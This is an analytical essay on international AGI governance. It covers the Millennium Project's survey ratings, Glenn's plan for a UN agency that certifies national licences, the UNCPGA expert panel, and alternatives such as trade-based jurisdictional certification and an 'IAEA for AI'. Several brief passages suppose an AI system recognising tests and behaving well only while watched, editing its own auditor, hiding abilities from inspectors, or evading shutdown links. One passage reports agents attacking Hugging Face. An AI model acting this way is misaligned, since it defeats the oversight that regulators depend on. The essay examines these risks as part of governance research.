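Participants gave their highest ratings mainly to rules about how an AGI should behave, and rated the means of enforcing those rules lower. Three-quarters strongly supported a protected off-switch, but fewer than half strongly supported the unannounced inspections that could check whether a developer had installed one. One participant explained that built-in limits on the AGI seemed clearer and more realistic. Among the agency's tasks, deterring arms races was an exception and was rated highly, but it is a goal with no method specified.

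A low percentage does not necessarily mean opposition, because these figures count a score of 8 the same as a score of 1. The participant who preferred built-in limits may have been typical. In comments on other questions, participants called items sensible but gave them a 7 or 8 because the UN could not carry them out. One gave inspections an 8 for this reason, so the 47% excludes that vote. Another participant gave monitoring for early signs of superintelligence a 10, partly because a high score would encourage discussion of the subject. The scores therefore reflect how desirable and how practical a measure is and, in at least one case, the effect the rater hoped to have.

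Similarly, the 28% for learning from arms-control treaties does not show that the panel thought checking compliance was unimportant. Some participants may have doubted those treaties in particular, since one commented elsewhere in the survey that monitoring had worked badly for the weapons they cover, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to learn from.

Small differences between items mean little. Four requirements about switching an AGI off, worded slightly differently, scored between 65% and 75%. With fewer than 200 raters, chance could also move a result by several points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for wording or chance to explain.

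Some participants objected even to popular items. One said an off-switch might cause harm if an AGI was running a hospital, or give attackers a new target, and suggested turning off separate modules. Another pointed out that Asimov's three laws of robotics, which 60% rated 9 or 10, come from fiction, and that Asimov wrote stories about how they fail. A third doubted that anyone could prove alignment with international principles, which 50% rated 9 or 10, since people cannot prove their alignment to one another.

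The report's summary of recommendations lists the requirements without their scores, so weakly supported ones can look strongly backed. The first item under "For the UN" is learning from arms-control verification, which the panel rated lowest of all 41 requirements. The summary also includes continuous auditing by embedded software, although only 29% gave it top marks.

### How the panel rated the five governance models

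The multi-stakeholder model, which Glenn's team calls a "TransInstitution", would bring together governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. Narrow AI systems would carry out some of its functions and report to its human members. In the second model, a UN AGI agency would share its work with the World Trade Organization and the UN bodies for telecommunications and development. The other three models were AGI that emerges from many developers and belongs to nobody, internationally supervised computing centres, and a UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI.

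| Model | Published share, high or very high | Count | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body working with narrow AIs | 51% | 90 of 179 | 35 (20%) |
| UN AGI agency with partner agencies | 47% | 85 of 184 | 45 (24%) |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 84 of 187 | 46 (25%) |
| Internationally supervised computing centres | 42% | 75 of 180 | 64 (36%) |
| UN AI agency with two divisions | 41% | 78 of 190 | 49 (26%) |

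The first two published shares are slightly too high, because Glenn's team added percentages that it had already rounded. The counts give 50.3% and 46.2%, a difference of about 4 points. If these were two independent random samples, the standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance would typically move it, would be

√(0.503 × 0.497 / 179 + 0.462 × 0.538 / 184) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 points. A gap smaller than one standard error gives no good reason to think that the first model was really more popular than the second. Researchers usually look for a gap of about two standard errors. Even the 9 points between first and last place come to only 1.8.

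The samples were not independent, however, because many of the same people must have rated several models. The real uncertainty in the difference is less than 5 points if people who liked one model tended to like the other, and more if they tended to dislike it. Calculating it would require each person's ratings, but the report gives only totals for each model. Participants could also read one another's comments before settling on an answer, so different people's ratings of the same model may not have been independent either.

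The samples were also not random, which is the more serious problem. A standard error measures only the uncertainty from random sampling, not whether the people who chose to answer were representative of AI experts, diplomats or any other group.

This panel was, on average, lukewarm about every model. Even the leading one got favourable ratings from just over half of the panel. The supervised computing centres divided people most, because they ranked fourth by favourable ratings but had by far the most unfavourable ones. Scoring the answers from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) gives averages from 3.4 for the multi-stakeholder body down to 3.1 for the computing centres, which fall to last place.

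It is also unclear what some participants were rating. The multi-stakeholder item combined two ideas, and one participant liked using narrow AI but expected that deciding who should belong to the body would be very difficult. Several comments on decentralised AGI were predictions that it would happen anyway, rather than judgments that it would be an effective form of governance. That question also named SingularityNET, whose head, Goertzel, was one of the 55 experts and later wrote one of the scenarios.

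The five models were also not mutually exclusive. A UN agency could have two divisions and partner agencies and also supervise computing centres, so someone could consistently rate all three models highly. To find out which model people preferred, the survey would have had to ask them to choose one or rank them.

The choice of models also limited the result. In slides from November 2023, the team listed first an agency with enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, but commented that it would probably be "too static to manage AGI". The survey offered neither that model nor a treaty to stop AGI, although Yudkowsky had argued in phase 1 for stopping. The winning model resembled an idea that Glenn already favoured. An appendix to the phase 1 report, taken from a paper he wrote for the European Commission, describes a decentralised TransInstitution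 as possibly the most effective option and the hardest to establish.

In the final question, participants could add what they thought was missing, and many did. One wanted to copy aviation's system. Another preferred the system for medicines, where producers test their own products and can lose their licences, and several liked the idea of an international certification mark. Some suggested that no country should have a veto, or that rules should expire after a time. Others expected that no global model would work until AGI was mature, or thought that military researchers would build it first, outside any agency's reach. The report lists these suggestions without sorting or counting them.

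### Who answered, and what the questions assumed

People recruited through a futures-research network who choose to answer a long questionnaire about AGI governance are likely to take the subject more seriously than most. The network also shaped the panel's makeup. The participants included five people from the Spanish firm LKS and several members of the Millennium Project, including Glenn, who led the study.

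Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Of all participants, 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and only 3% from Africa. The report does not break the results down by gender, region or profession, so readers cannot tell how much these imbalances affected the ratings. The Finnish discussion group had asked after phase 1 for an analysis by participants' background.

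Other organisations are more open about the limits of such surveys. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024), at Elon University in the United States, described its autumn 2023 survey of experts' views on AI as a "nonscientific canvassing (based on a nonrandom sample)". Glenn's team gave no such warning alongside its percentages.

The questions also assumed there would be a UN agency. Four of the six questions about requirements were about what the agency should do or what its certification of national licences should include, and none was about whether there should be one. Opponents could give low scores, skip the question or object in the comments, and some did. One participant trusted private competition more than public regulation, and another expected a UN agency to have no effect on bad actors.

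Before the survey opened, Glenn had already called for a UN convention and a UN AGI agency to enforce its rules, in a press release of August 2023. The survey could help him refine that plan, but it could not test whether the panel would have chosen a UN agency without prompting. The closest it came was a question about an agency with partner organisations, which 46% rated high or very high and 29% rated "50/50".

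The project's later recommendations did not strictly follow the survey scores. The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) asks governments to support a group of willing states in drafting a UN convention with separate sections for ANI and AGI. A UN agency divided in the same way had ranked last in the survey by favourable ratings, and several participants had warned that the boundary between the two would be hard to draw. A two-section treaty differs from a two-division agency, but it would need the same boundary.

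The reported size of the panel has also changed. The 2024 report says that 338 people signed in, 229 answered and 113 did not, although 338 minus 229 is 109. The Millennium Project's website now says that 335 people "assessed" 40 regulations and five models. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), the page for the latest report, describes a survey of 335 people and counts 41 requirements. The differences between 338 and 335 and between 40 and 41 are trivial, but counting everyone who signed in as a participant makes the panel look almost 50% larger than the 229 who answered. No more than 190 people rated any one model.

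### Glenn's 2025 book and the scenarios to 2035

In 2025, Glenn published the first two phases as a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an announcement by the South Asian foresight network SAFN, called it the most extensive international assessment to date. The book also contains a scenario for 2050 in which AGI makes possible a "self-actualization economy" where people are free to develop themselves. This scenario is separate from the five in phase 3, which end in 2035.

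The Millennium Project released those five scenarios in August 2026, in a 169-page report that also covers the earlier phases. In 2023, Glenn's team had planned to use them to test several governance models in detail. Unlike a score out of 10, a scenario lets readers follow a set of assumptions over time and look for points where an institution might fail, though it does not predict what will happen.

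The project describes the five only in outline, as a range from failure to success. Each has a different author:

- Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, had argued in phase 1 that governments would sign treaties to slow AGI and then ignore them. He put more hope in systems under decentralised and democratic control.
- Mariana Todorova represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, and was a member of Glenn's UN panel.
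- David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, thinks that a worldwide pause is more likely than not.
- José Cordeiro, the author of *Death of Death*, chairs the project's Node in Venezuela.
- Jerome Glenn wrote the fifth.

The scenario writers' opinions differ considerably, especially Goertzel's and Wood's, so the five scenarios should be more varied than if one person had written them all. But everyone except Goertzel was on the team that ran phase 1, and that team also included an editor from SingularityNET. The scenarios can help people think through the proposals, but they are not an independent check on the project's conclusions.

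The new report also relies on survey answers that the panel gave at the end of 2023, before the UN had created its Scientific Panel or its Global Dialogue, and two and a half years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some participants might now think differently about inspections or about what the UN can do, but the Millennium Project has not published a repeat of the survey.

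## A United Nations agency that certifies national licences

Under Glenn's plan, national governments would license AGI and a new UN agency would certify how they do it. Governments have police and courts that can act against a company, while the UN does not. The agency would give countries a common standard and an outside check that the others apply it. In May 2025 a panel of nine experts chaired by Glenn brought a version of this plan to the UN.

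### The case for the UN

The panel's argument starts with competition. "Nations and corporations are prioritizing speed over security," its members wrote, in a passage reprinted in David Wood's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) on his blog, dw2. The panel holds companies responsible for making AGI safe, but believes that the race to build it first pushes them to work on capabilities instead. A government could likewise fear falling behind if it tightened its own laws. Rules that bind every competitor at once would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious.

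The panel wanted the UN to lead because AGI could harm any country, wherever someone built it. Its members therefore thought every country should have a voice, and only the UN seemed well placed to provide one. They described the UN as a neutral platform for "setting global standards, building an international legal framework, and creating incentives for compliance". They did not specify the incentives, but they wanted all countries to have access to AGI's benefits, which could persuade countries that will never build AGI to join. They thought AGI might arrive before 2030 and governance would take years to set up, so they wanted the UN to start at once.

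This supports common rules more than it supports the UN in particular, because the panel did not compare the UN with any other forum. In The Millennium Project's Delphi survey, one participant considered the UN the only feasible place for global governance that everyone could take part in. Another thought trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over commercial and military research. A third feared that giving the UN too much control would politicise the subject. The UN's main advantage is its legitimacy with countries that would be affected by AGI but did not build it, but the plan also needs support from the countries that build it.

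### Who convened the panel

The UNCPGA, the council of former Assembly presidents, dates from 1992. Wood compares it to Britain's House of Lords, but the council lacks the Lords' power to amend and delay laws.

The Council asked for the panel at its meeting in Seoul in 2024. Besides Glenn, the members were:

- Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the computer scientists
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
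- Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute
- José Jaime Villalobos, an international lawyer at the same institute
- Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
- Joon Ho Kwak, an adviser to South Korea's AI safety institute
- Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI ethics at UNESCO

A senior Chinese adviser and prominent Western scientists agreed on one text, which is encouraging, but they sat on the panel as independent experts and could not commit their governments. Five of the nine (Glenn, Todorova, Bengio, Russell and Tallinn) had also contributed to the first phase of the Millennium Project's study, so their support is not an independent endorsement of Glenn's ideas.

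The Council had also decided part of the panel's recommendations in advance. The panel's terms of reference appear in the Dutch edition of its report, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). In them, the Council told members to stress the urgency of the subject and described a special session of the General Assembly as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a worldwide conversation. The panel was due to begin work in January 2025 and report in April. Its main recommendation was a session of the General Assembly.

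Some news outlets mistook the report for a statement by the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opened with "The United Nations has warned", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* also attributed the warning to the UN. The report went to the president of the Assembly, but member states have not adopted it, so it is not UN policy. Fair Observer's opinion article *The UN's New AI Panel* is more accurate in calling the Council a "nonprofit".

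### What the panel recommended in May 2025

The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI. Its other four recommendations were topics for that session to consider.

**A global observatory** would track progress towards AGI and give member states early warnings. The panel wanted it to draw on the UN's Scientific Panel, which the Assembly had not yet set up, and on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready countries are for AI. The panel did not say how the observatory would get information that companies keep secret. Unless the law required developers to report, the observatory would depend on what they chose to publish.

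The Scientific Panel now does some of this work. In May 2026, Bengio was pessimistic about it. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides by Glenn (2026) for the UNCPGA, quotes him as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI and that some members resisted discussing loss of control because they found it too hypothetical. By September the panel had published a brief on loss of control, using the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. The brief appeared about ten weeks after the attack, too late to count as an early warning.

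The report's recommendation closest to Glenn's licensing plan is a certification system for safe and trustworthy AGI. The text under that heading only repeats a general paragraph about the need for strong governance, probably because of an editing mistake. It does not say who would certify what, or against which standard. In *Future of AGI*, slides from a talk in Finland, Glenn (2025) adds that certification would cover security, development and use, and would involve verifying that an AGI is aligned, under control and not deceptive.

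**A framework convention** would set shared aims and leave room for flexible protocols. The panel wanted it to define levels of risk, with stricter international action at each level, ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest work. It would also set "red lines", limits that nobody may cross in developing AGI. This is a lot to ask, because states usually agree on framework conventions quickly by postponing such details. Glenn estimated in an earlier paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, that an AGI treaty and its enforcement system might take ten or twenty years or more. In his 2025 slides, he wanted national licensing and an international agency within three years.

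A feasibility study would examine whether to create a UN agency for AGI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The panel did not recommend the agency in this proposal, although its conclusion lists a dedicated agency as part of the UN-led approach. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had also stopped short of recommending one.

### The request for a General Assembly session

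The campaign for a session began before the panel existed. In The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), sent on 9 September, 230 people from politics, business and research asked Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the Assembly, to convene a special session on AGI. They wanted the session to set up a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention, which could later lead to an agency.

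Yang could not have granted this request alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states (currently 97) requests one, so the campaign needs support from governments more than signatures.

The Millennium Project's announcement of the panel's report, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), predicted official UN briefings in the coming months. In September 2025, the Council had dinner with Annalena Baerbock, Yang's successor. They discussed AGI among other subjects, and arrangements to brief member states were under way, according to Glenn's *Mini Trip Report* (2025). That November, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn was still urging his audience to write to their presidents and foreign ministers to ask for a session.

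By May 2026, some forty people, including Glenn, had repeated the request in the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. They also asked the Assembly president's office to send the panel's report to member states and brief them on it, which suggests that the office had not yet done so. In his slides for the UNCPGA that month, 20 months after the first letter, Glenn listed a request by member states for a special session as "for discussion", next to whether to write more Club of Rome letters. No public record shows that the Assembly had held or scheduled a session on AGI by late November 2026.

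Wood had predicted something like this. Writing on dw2, he welcomed the panel's report but doubted that the Assembly would ever pay enough attention to AGI. AI in general does now get the Assembly's attention. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

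The larger obstacle is disagreement about what the UN should do. At that debate, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight to manage AI risks, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

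In November, an Assembly committee approved a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed 79 to 57 over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed it with Belarus, North Korea and others. A Russian diplomat quoted in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) said the draft also called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against monopolies. Some states may therefore have opposed its sponsors or its economic demands rather than a role for the UN. Even so, a convention that imposed real duties would probably meet more resistance than this draft.

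### From proof of safety to a national licence

Suppose a company called Halden has built an AGI that can rewrite parts of its own code. Its government has joined an AGI convention and set up a licensing authority. The Millennium Project's 2024 recommendations list the duties of developers, governments and the UN in no single sequence, but in Halden's case they would probably arise in roughly this order.

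First, Halden has to prove that the AGI is safe and aligned with recognised values, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. A national law would have to require and define this proof, but nobody knows how to define it. One participant in the survey found "safety" too vague. Another called provable AGI a "fantasy", since outsiders can judge only what a mind does, not what its ideas mean from the inside. Testing is of limited help because a system that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Glenn's 2025 slides cite a finding that Claude 3.7, an AI model from Anthropic, often recognised when researchers were testing its alignment.

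Because nobody can yet supply strict proof, the authority would have to refuse every licence or accept some risk. The participant who found "safety" too vague suggested starting with a few red lines, such as an AGI copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring formal proof that the system will not cross them. These rules are clearer, but current methods cannot prove that a large AI model will comply with them either.

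An independent auditor then examines Halden's evidence and its training data. The auditor needs a legal right to inspect the model, and the law must specify who appoints and pays the auditor. One participant wondered which organisation could be impartial. Another wanted regulators' staff to earn enough to resist bribes and their families to be protected from criminals. A third pointed out that nobody could realistically audit trillions of tokens of training data.

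If Halden passes, the national authority grants the licence. The authority must also check the company's security and staff vetting, and national law must say who is liable if the AGI causes harm. Most countries have no such licensing law. In May 2026, Glenn suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, write a model law that countries could adopt. This would save them work, but each parliament could still reject the model law.

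The licence may also come too late. An auditor can examine only an existing system, so Halden must build and run the AGI before it can pass the audit. Glenn wants licences for development as well as use, but a development licence would need other conditions, such as good security and a limit on compute.

Halden could avoid the authority by building the AGI for its country's armed forces, because the Millennium Project's survey asked only about licences for non-military systems. One participant thought that limit contradicted the aim of preventing an arms race. Another asked how a civilian agency could stop military agencies from spreading AGI.

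This is a serious gap. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the arsenals of five states, but its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and inspections of their civilian facilities help verify that they keep that promise. The licensing plan contains no similar promise about military AGI. One participant proposed a parallel military arrangement through the Security Council, but wanted it to be optional. The UNCPGA panel listed swarms of AGI-controlled weapons among the main dangers but did not say how its convention would apply to armed forces.

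### What the UN would certify

The UN agency's role at the next stage is unclear. Most of the 2024 recommendations have it certify a country's licensing procedure, but one refers to "UN certification of a national license", which suggests that the agency would approve each licence separately. Certifying procedures would mean reviewing each country periodically, while certifying every licence would require enough technical staff to act as a second regulator for every AGI, and governments would have to let the agency overrule their decisions.

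In either case, states would first have to create the agency by treaty and agree on what happens when a country fails certification. The Millennium Project describes national licensing as a "trust label", which matters only if someone acts on it. Governments can ban airlines based in countries with poor aviation safety oversight. AGI convention members could likewise agree to keep out systems from uncertified countries, although blocking an online service is harder than stopping an aircraft from landing.

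One survey participant thought the UN should rely on persuasion because it probably could not enforce rules in sovereign countries. The Millennium Project would leave enforcement to national governments. This works if Halden's government wants to control the company and needs a reliable standard, but not if it sees Halden as a national asset and ignores its violations. The countries with the most advanced developers have the most to gain from ignoring violations.

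### Continuous audit and surprise inspections

Glenn's earlier paper argues that an AGI needs continuous auditing because it can keep rewriting its code. A yearly check, like a financial audit, could soon be out of date. Halden would therefore have to build audit software into its AGI and connect it to the national authority, which would be linked to the UN agency. If the AGI did something unexpected, the software would pause it and start an investigation. National law would have to require Halden to install the software, and the convention would have to give an international body access to live data from a private company's system.

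The Millennium Project also suggests putting UN governance software into every certified AGI and updating it continually, like antivirus software. Attackers could exploit this software just as they could an off-switch, and anyone who tampered with an update could reach every certified AGI at once. A mistake could also spread widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Separate software for each country would limit the damage but make it harder for the UN to apply one standard.

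Halden's AGI might also alter the auditor, since it can edit code. The 2024 plan relies on narrow AI auditors, which may not keep up with a more capable system. In one future described in Glenn's earlier paper, only an AGI can keep up with other AGIs, so the UN agency uses one to help govern them. Someone would then have to certify the UN's AGI as well.

Authorised inspectors could also visit Halden without warning. They would need a right of entry under national law, and a convention could secure the government's consent to international inspectors in advance. One participant objected that companies would not want to reveal their training data, and wanted inspectors to check only the AGI's output. That would protect Halden's secrets, but inspectors could miss a dangerous ability that the AGI had learned to hide. Another participant suggested that national agencies examine the code and report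 to the UN. Governments might accept this more easily, but the UN would have to trust the national authority it was supposed to check.

### Shutdown, chip restrictions and the Security Council veto

Suppose inspectors find that Halden has disabled the audit software. The national authority could withdraw the licence and order a shutdown if the law allowed it. Glenn's 2025 slides propose a "safety pause link" from users to the national authority, with a further link to the UN agency. In his earlier paper, a treaty would authorise Interpol to freeze an unlicensed AGI immediately, as well as one that failed an audit but kept running.

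Interpol helps national police forces share information and has no power of its own to seize or switch off a system. A treaty could grant that power, but Interpol would also need a technical way to use it. A licensed AGI might contain a link for this purpose, but an unlicensed one probably would not. If someone had copied Halden's model, shutting down the original would not stop the copy.

The Millennium Project would restrict chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders. A UN agency would need Halden's own government to cut off its electricity and exporting countries to stop selling it chips. One participant argued that the UN's present charter doesn't allow such action. That is true for a new agency, but the Security Council already has some of the necessary authority. If it finds a threat to peace, it can order all UN members to restrict trade with a country, as it has done with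 North Korea.

But each of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) can veto such an order. The Council might act against Halden if none of the five wanted to protect its home country, but it could not act against an American or Chinese company whose government objected. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power.

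The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The US representative, Michael Kratsios, said that countries must not let their talks about AI turn into global governance. CNews reports that China's representative, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. Under its present administration, the United States seems very likely to veto sanctions proposed on behalf of an AGI agency.

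States could avoid the veto by writing penalties into the convention itself. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that have not joined. AGI convention members could agree to stop chip exports to offenders, but this would require the main chip suppliers to take part. The United States, home of Nvidia, rejects global control of AI. Taiwan, home of TSMC, is not a UN member and could not join in the usual way, so members would need a separate arrangement with it.

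## Several specialised bodies instead of one agency

Glenn's proposed UN agency could not start work until states agreed on a treaty. Other writers propose dividing the work among several bodies, so that each could start when its own members were ready.

The main reason to divide it is that the tasks need different members and different powers.

| Task | Who has to take part | What the body needs | How it could start |
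|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Independent experts from many countries | Evidence, including from companies | A vote of the UN General Assembly |
| Setting standards | Regulators, engineers and leading developers | Technical skill and wide acceptance | An agreement between regulators |
| Inspection | States that host developers and large data centres | A legal right to enter and examine | A treaty among those states |
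| Sharing benefits | Donors, companies and countries without advanced AI | Money, computing power and models | A fund or partnership |

The UN's Scientific Panel began work even though the United States voted against appointing its members. If the Panel had been part of an agency with inspectors, it might still be waiting for a treaty to give them a right of entry.

Within a single agency, one task could also interfere with another. Scientists have to look impartial, which is harder if their colleagues are accusing a government of cheating. A programme for sharing AI is meant to have as many members as possible, but inspectors who examine secret models have to limit who sees those models.

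The drawback of dividing the work among several bodies is that the easiest tasks to start do the least to stop a dangerous AGI. Governments could support a scientific panel and a fund for years without anyone inspecting a laboratory.

### Four institutions for advanced AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified eight tasks that might need international bodies and grouped them into four models, without claiming that this grouping was the best one. Its eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would oversee.

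A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate change. Its main weakness is the lack of research to summarise, whereas the 234 scientists who wrote a recent IPCC assessment could draw on 14,000 papers. With so little settled science, governments' interests could more easily influence the conclusions. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a real consensus, and suggested that smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. The UN's Scientific Panel is now the closest thing to this Commission, and its first report contained only what all 40 members could accept.

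An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did. The checks could range from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Stricter checks give better information but are harder to agree on. The main weakness is that states may not want to join. Ho and colleagues suggested rewarding members with access to AI or computing power, but the leading states already have both. The standards could also fall behind the technology, since leading models may be outdated and widely available within a year.

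A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, adapt or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, much as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with vaccines. Its main weakness is that the most useful systems can also be dangerous. A model that finds security flaws so that a hospital can fix them could find the same flaws for an attacker. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude some states or limit what it shared. Access alone may not help much, because many countries lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to make use of AI.

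An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Unlike a joint project to build AGI, it would do only safety research. The main weakness is that companies may refuse access to their best models for fear of having them copied. Researchers can run some tests just by sending questions to a model, but they need the weights to study its inner workings, though an older model may be good enough for that. The Project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most dangerous systems, so Ho and colleagues suggested letting them hold posts at both the Project and a company.

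These bodies would depend on one another. The Governance Organization might need the Collaborative's AI to attract members, and the Collaborative might need to make access conditional on following the Organization's rules. Separate bodies with different members would have to negotiate these arrangements, which departments of a single agency could settle internally.

### Certifying countries, with trade as the penalty

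Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, worked out a version of the Governance Organization with other colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They called their plan "jurisdictional certification", because the international body would certify a jurisdiction, meaning a territory with its own laws and regulators, instead of a company or an AI system. In outline, it works like this:

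1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its law, and its own regulator supervises developers.
3. The Organization examines the country's laws and regulator, and certifies the country if they meet the standards.
4. Members ban imports from uncertified countries if AI is part of the product or of its supply chain.
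5. Members also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries.
6. The Organization can make both trade restrictions a condition of certification.

Each member would be tempted to keep trading with an uncertified country and leave the boycott to others. The last step discourages this because a member that did so could lose its own certificate.

Glenn's UN agency would also certify how countries regulate AGI, but Trager's plan has a clearer penalty. If Halden's government ignored the company's violations, the country would lose its certificate. Halden could then no longer sell its AGI in member countries or buy their chips. Members would apply these restrictions themselves, so a Security Council veto could not stop them.

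Part of the plan comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries and leaves it to governments to restrict flights, although Ho and colleagues write that states keep out flights from countries without "ICAO-certification". In 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in Thailand's supervision of airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later lowered its own safety rating for Thailand. Thai officials re-examined the country's airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. ICAO had no power to punish anyone, but its audit helped bring about reform because Thai airlines needed to land abroad.

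The same pressure would be much weaker against the United States. Other countries lost little by restricting Thai airlines, but they would lose access to many of the best models if they banned American AI. American developers would still have a large home market, and US companies design most of the chips that members would withhold. Trager's plan could therefore work well against smaller countries if the United States took part, but hardly at all against the United States itself.

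Import bans would also be difficult to apply, because officials cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

Even a certified country can have a regulator that makes serious mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the world's most respected regulators when it left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They could do so because their regulators were independent of the FAA, which is an argument against relying on a single global body. AGI regulators would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing, because outsiders know so little about how these systems work.

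### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The comparison is attractive because the IAEA can send inspectors into sensitive facilities, which few other international bodies can do.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and check whether any is missing. The agency pays particular attention to quantities of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

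The IAEA cannot force its way into a country or punish it. It does not inspect the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers, and it leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection. It later expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After that programme came to light in 1991, the agency gained stronger powers to visit undeclared sites, but only in states that agree to them.

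The inspection system would carry over best to chips. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could keep a register and count the chips in a data centre. But inspectors can tell more about likely use from uranium than from a chip. Fuel for most reactors contains less than 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. The same chips can train a dangerous AGI or a weather model, so inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

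Trained models are even less like nuclear material. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Dangerous models may also become cheaper to build. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. These estimates date from 2022 and 2023, and the rate may have changed. Even a slower decline would give inspectors more places to watch. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

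Critics whose work Hatz reviewed also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it would cost far more. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In their view, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. Without such an agreement, an AI inspectorate would have no commitments to verify.

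Hatz is more positive about the comparison, since finding out which nuclear policies would fail for AI is useful in itself. The IAEA's early history also supports those who want to start small. The agency opened in 1957, eleven years before states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and much of its early work promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy. An AI agency could likewise begin with standards and technical help and add inspectors later, although states might never agree to inspections.

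### The UN advisory body's answer, and proposals from 2026

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence preferred a network to an agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and it limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. These objections concerned timing and political support, and did not imply that an agency would fail.

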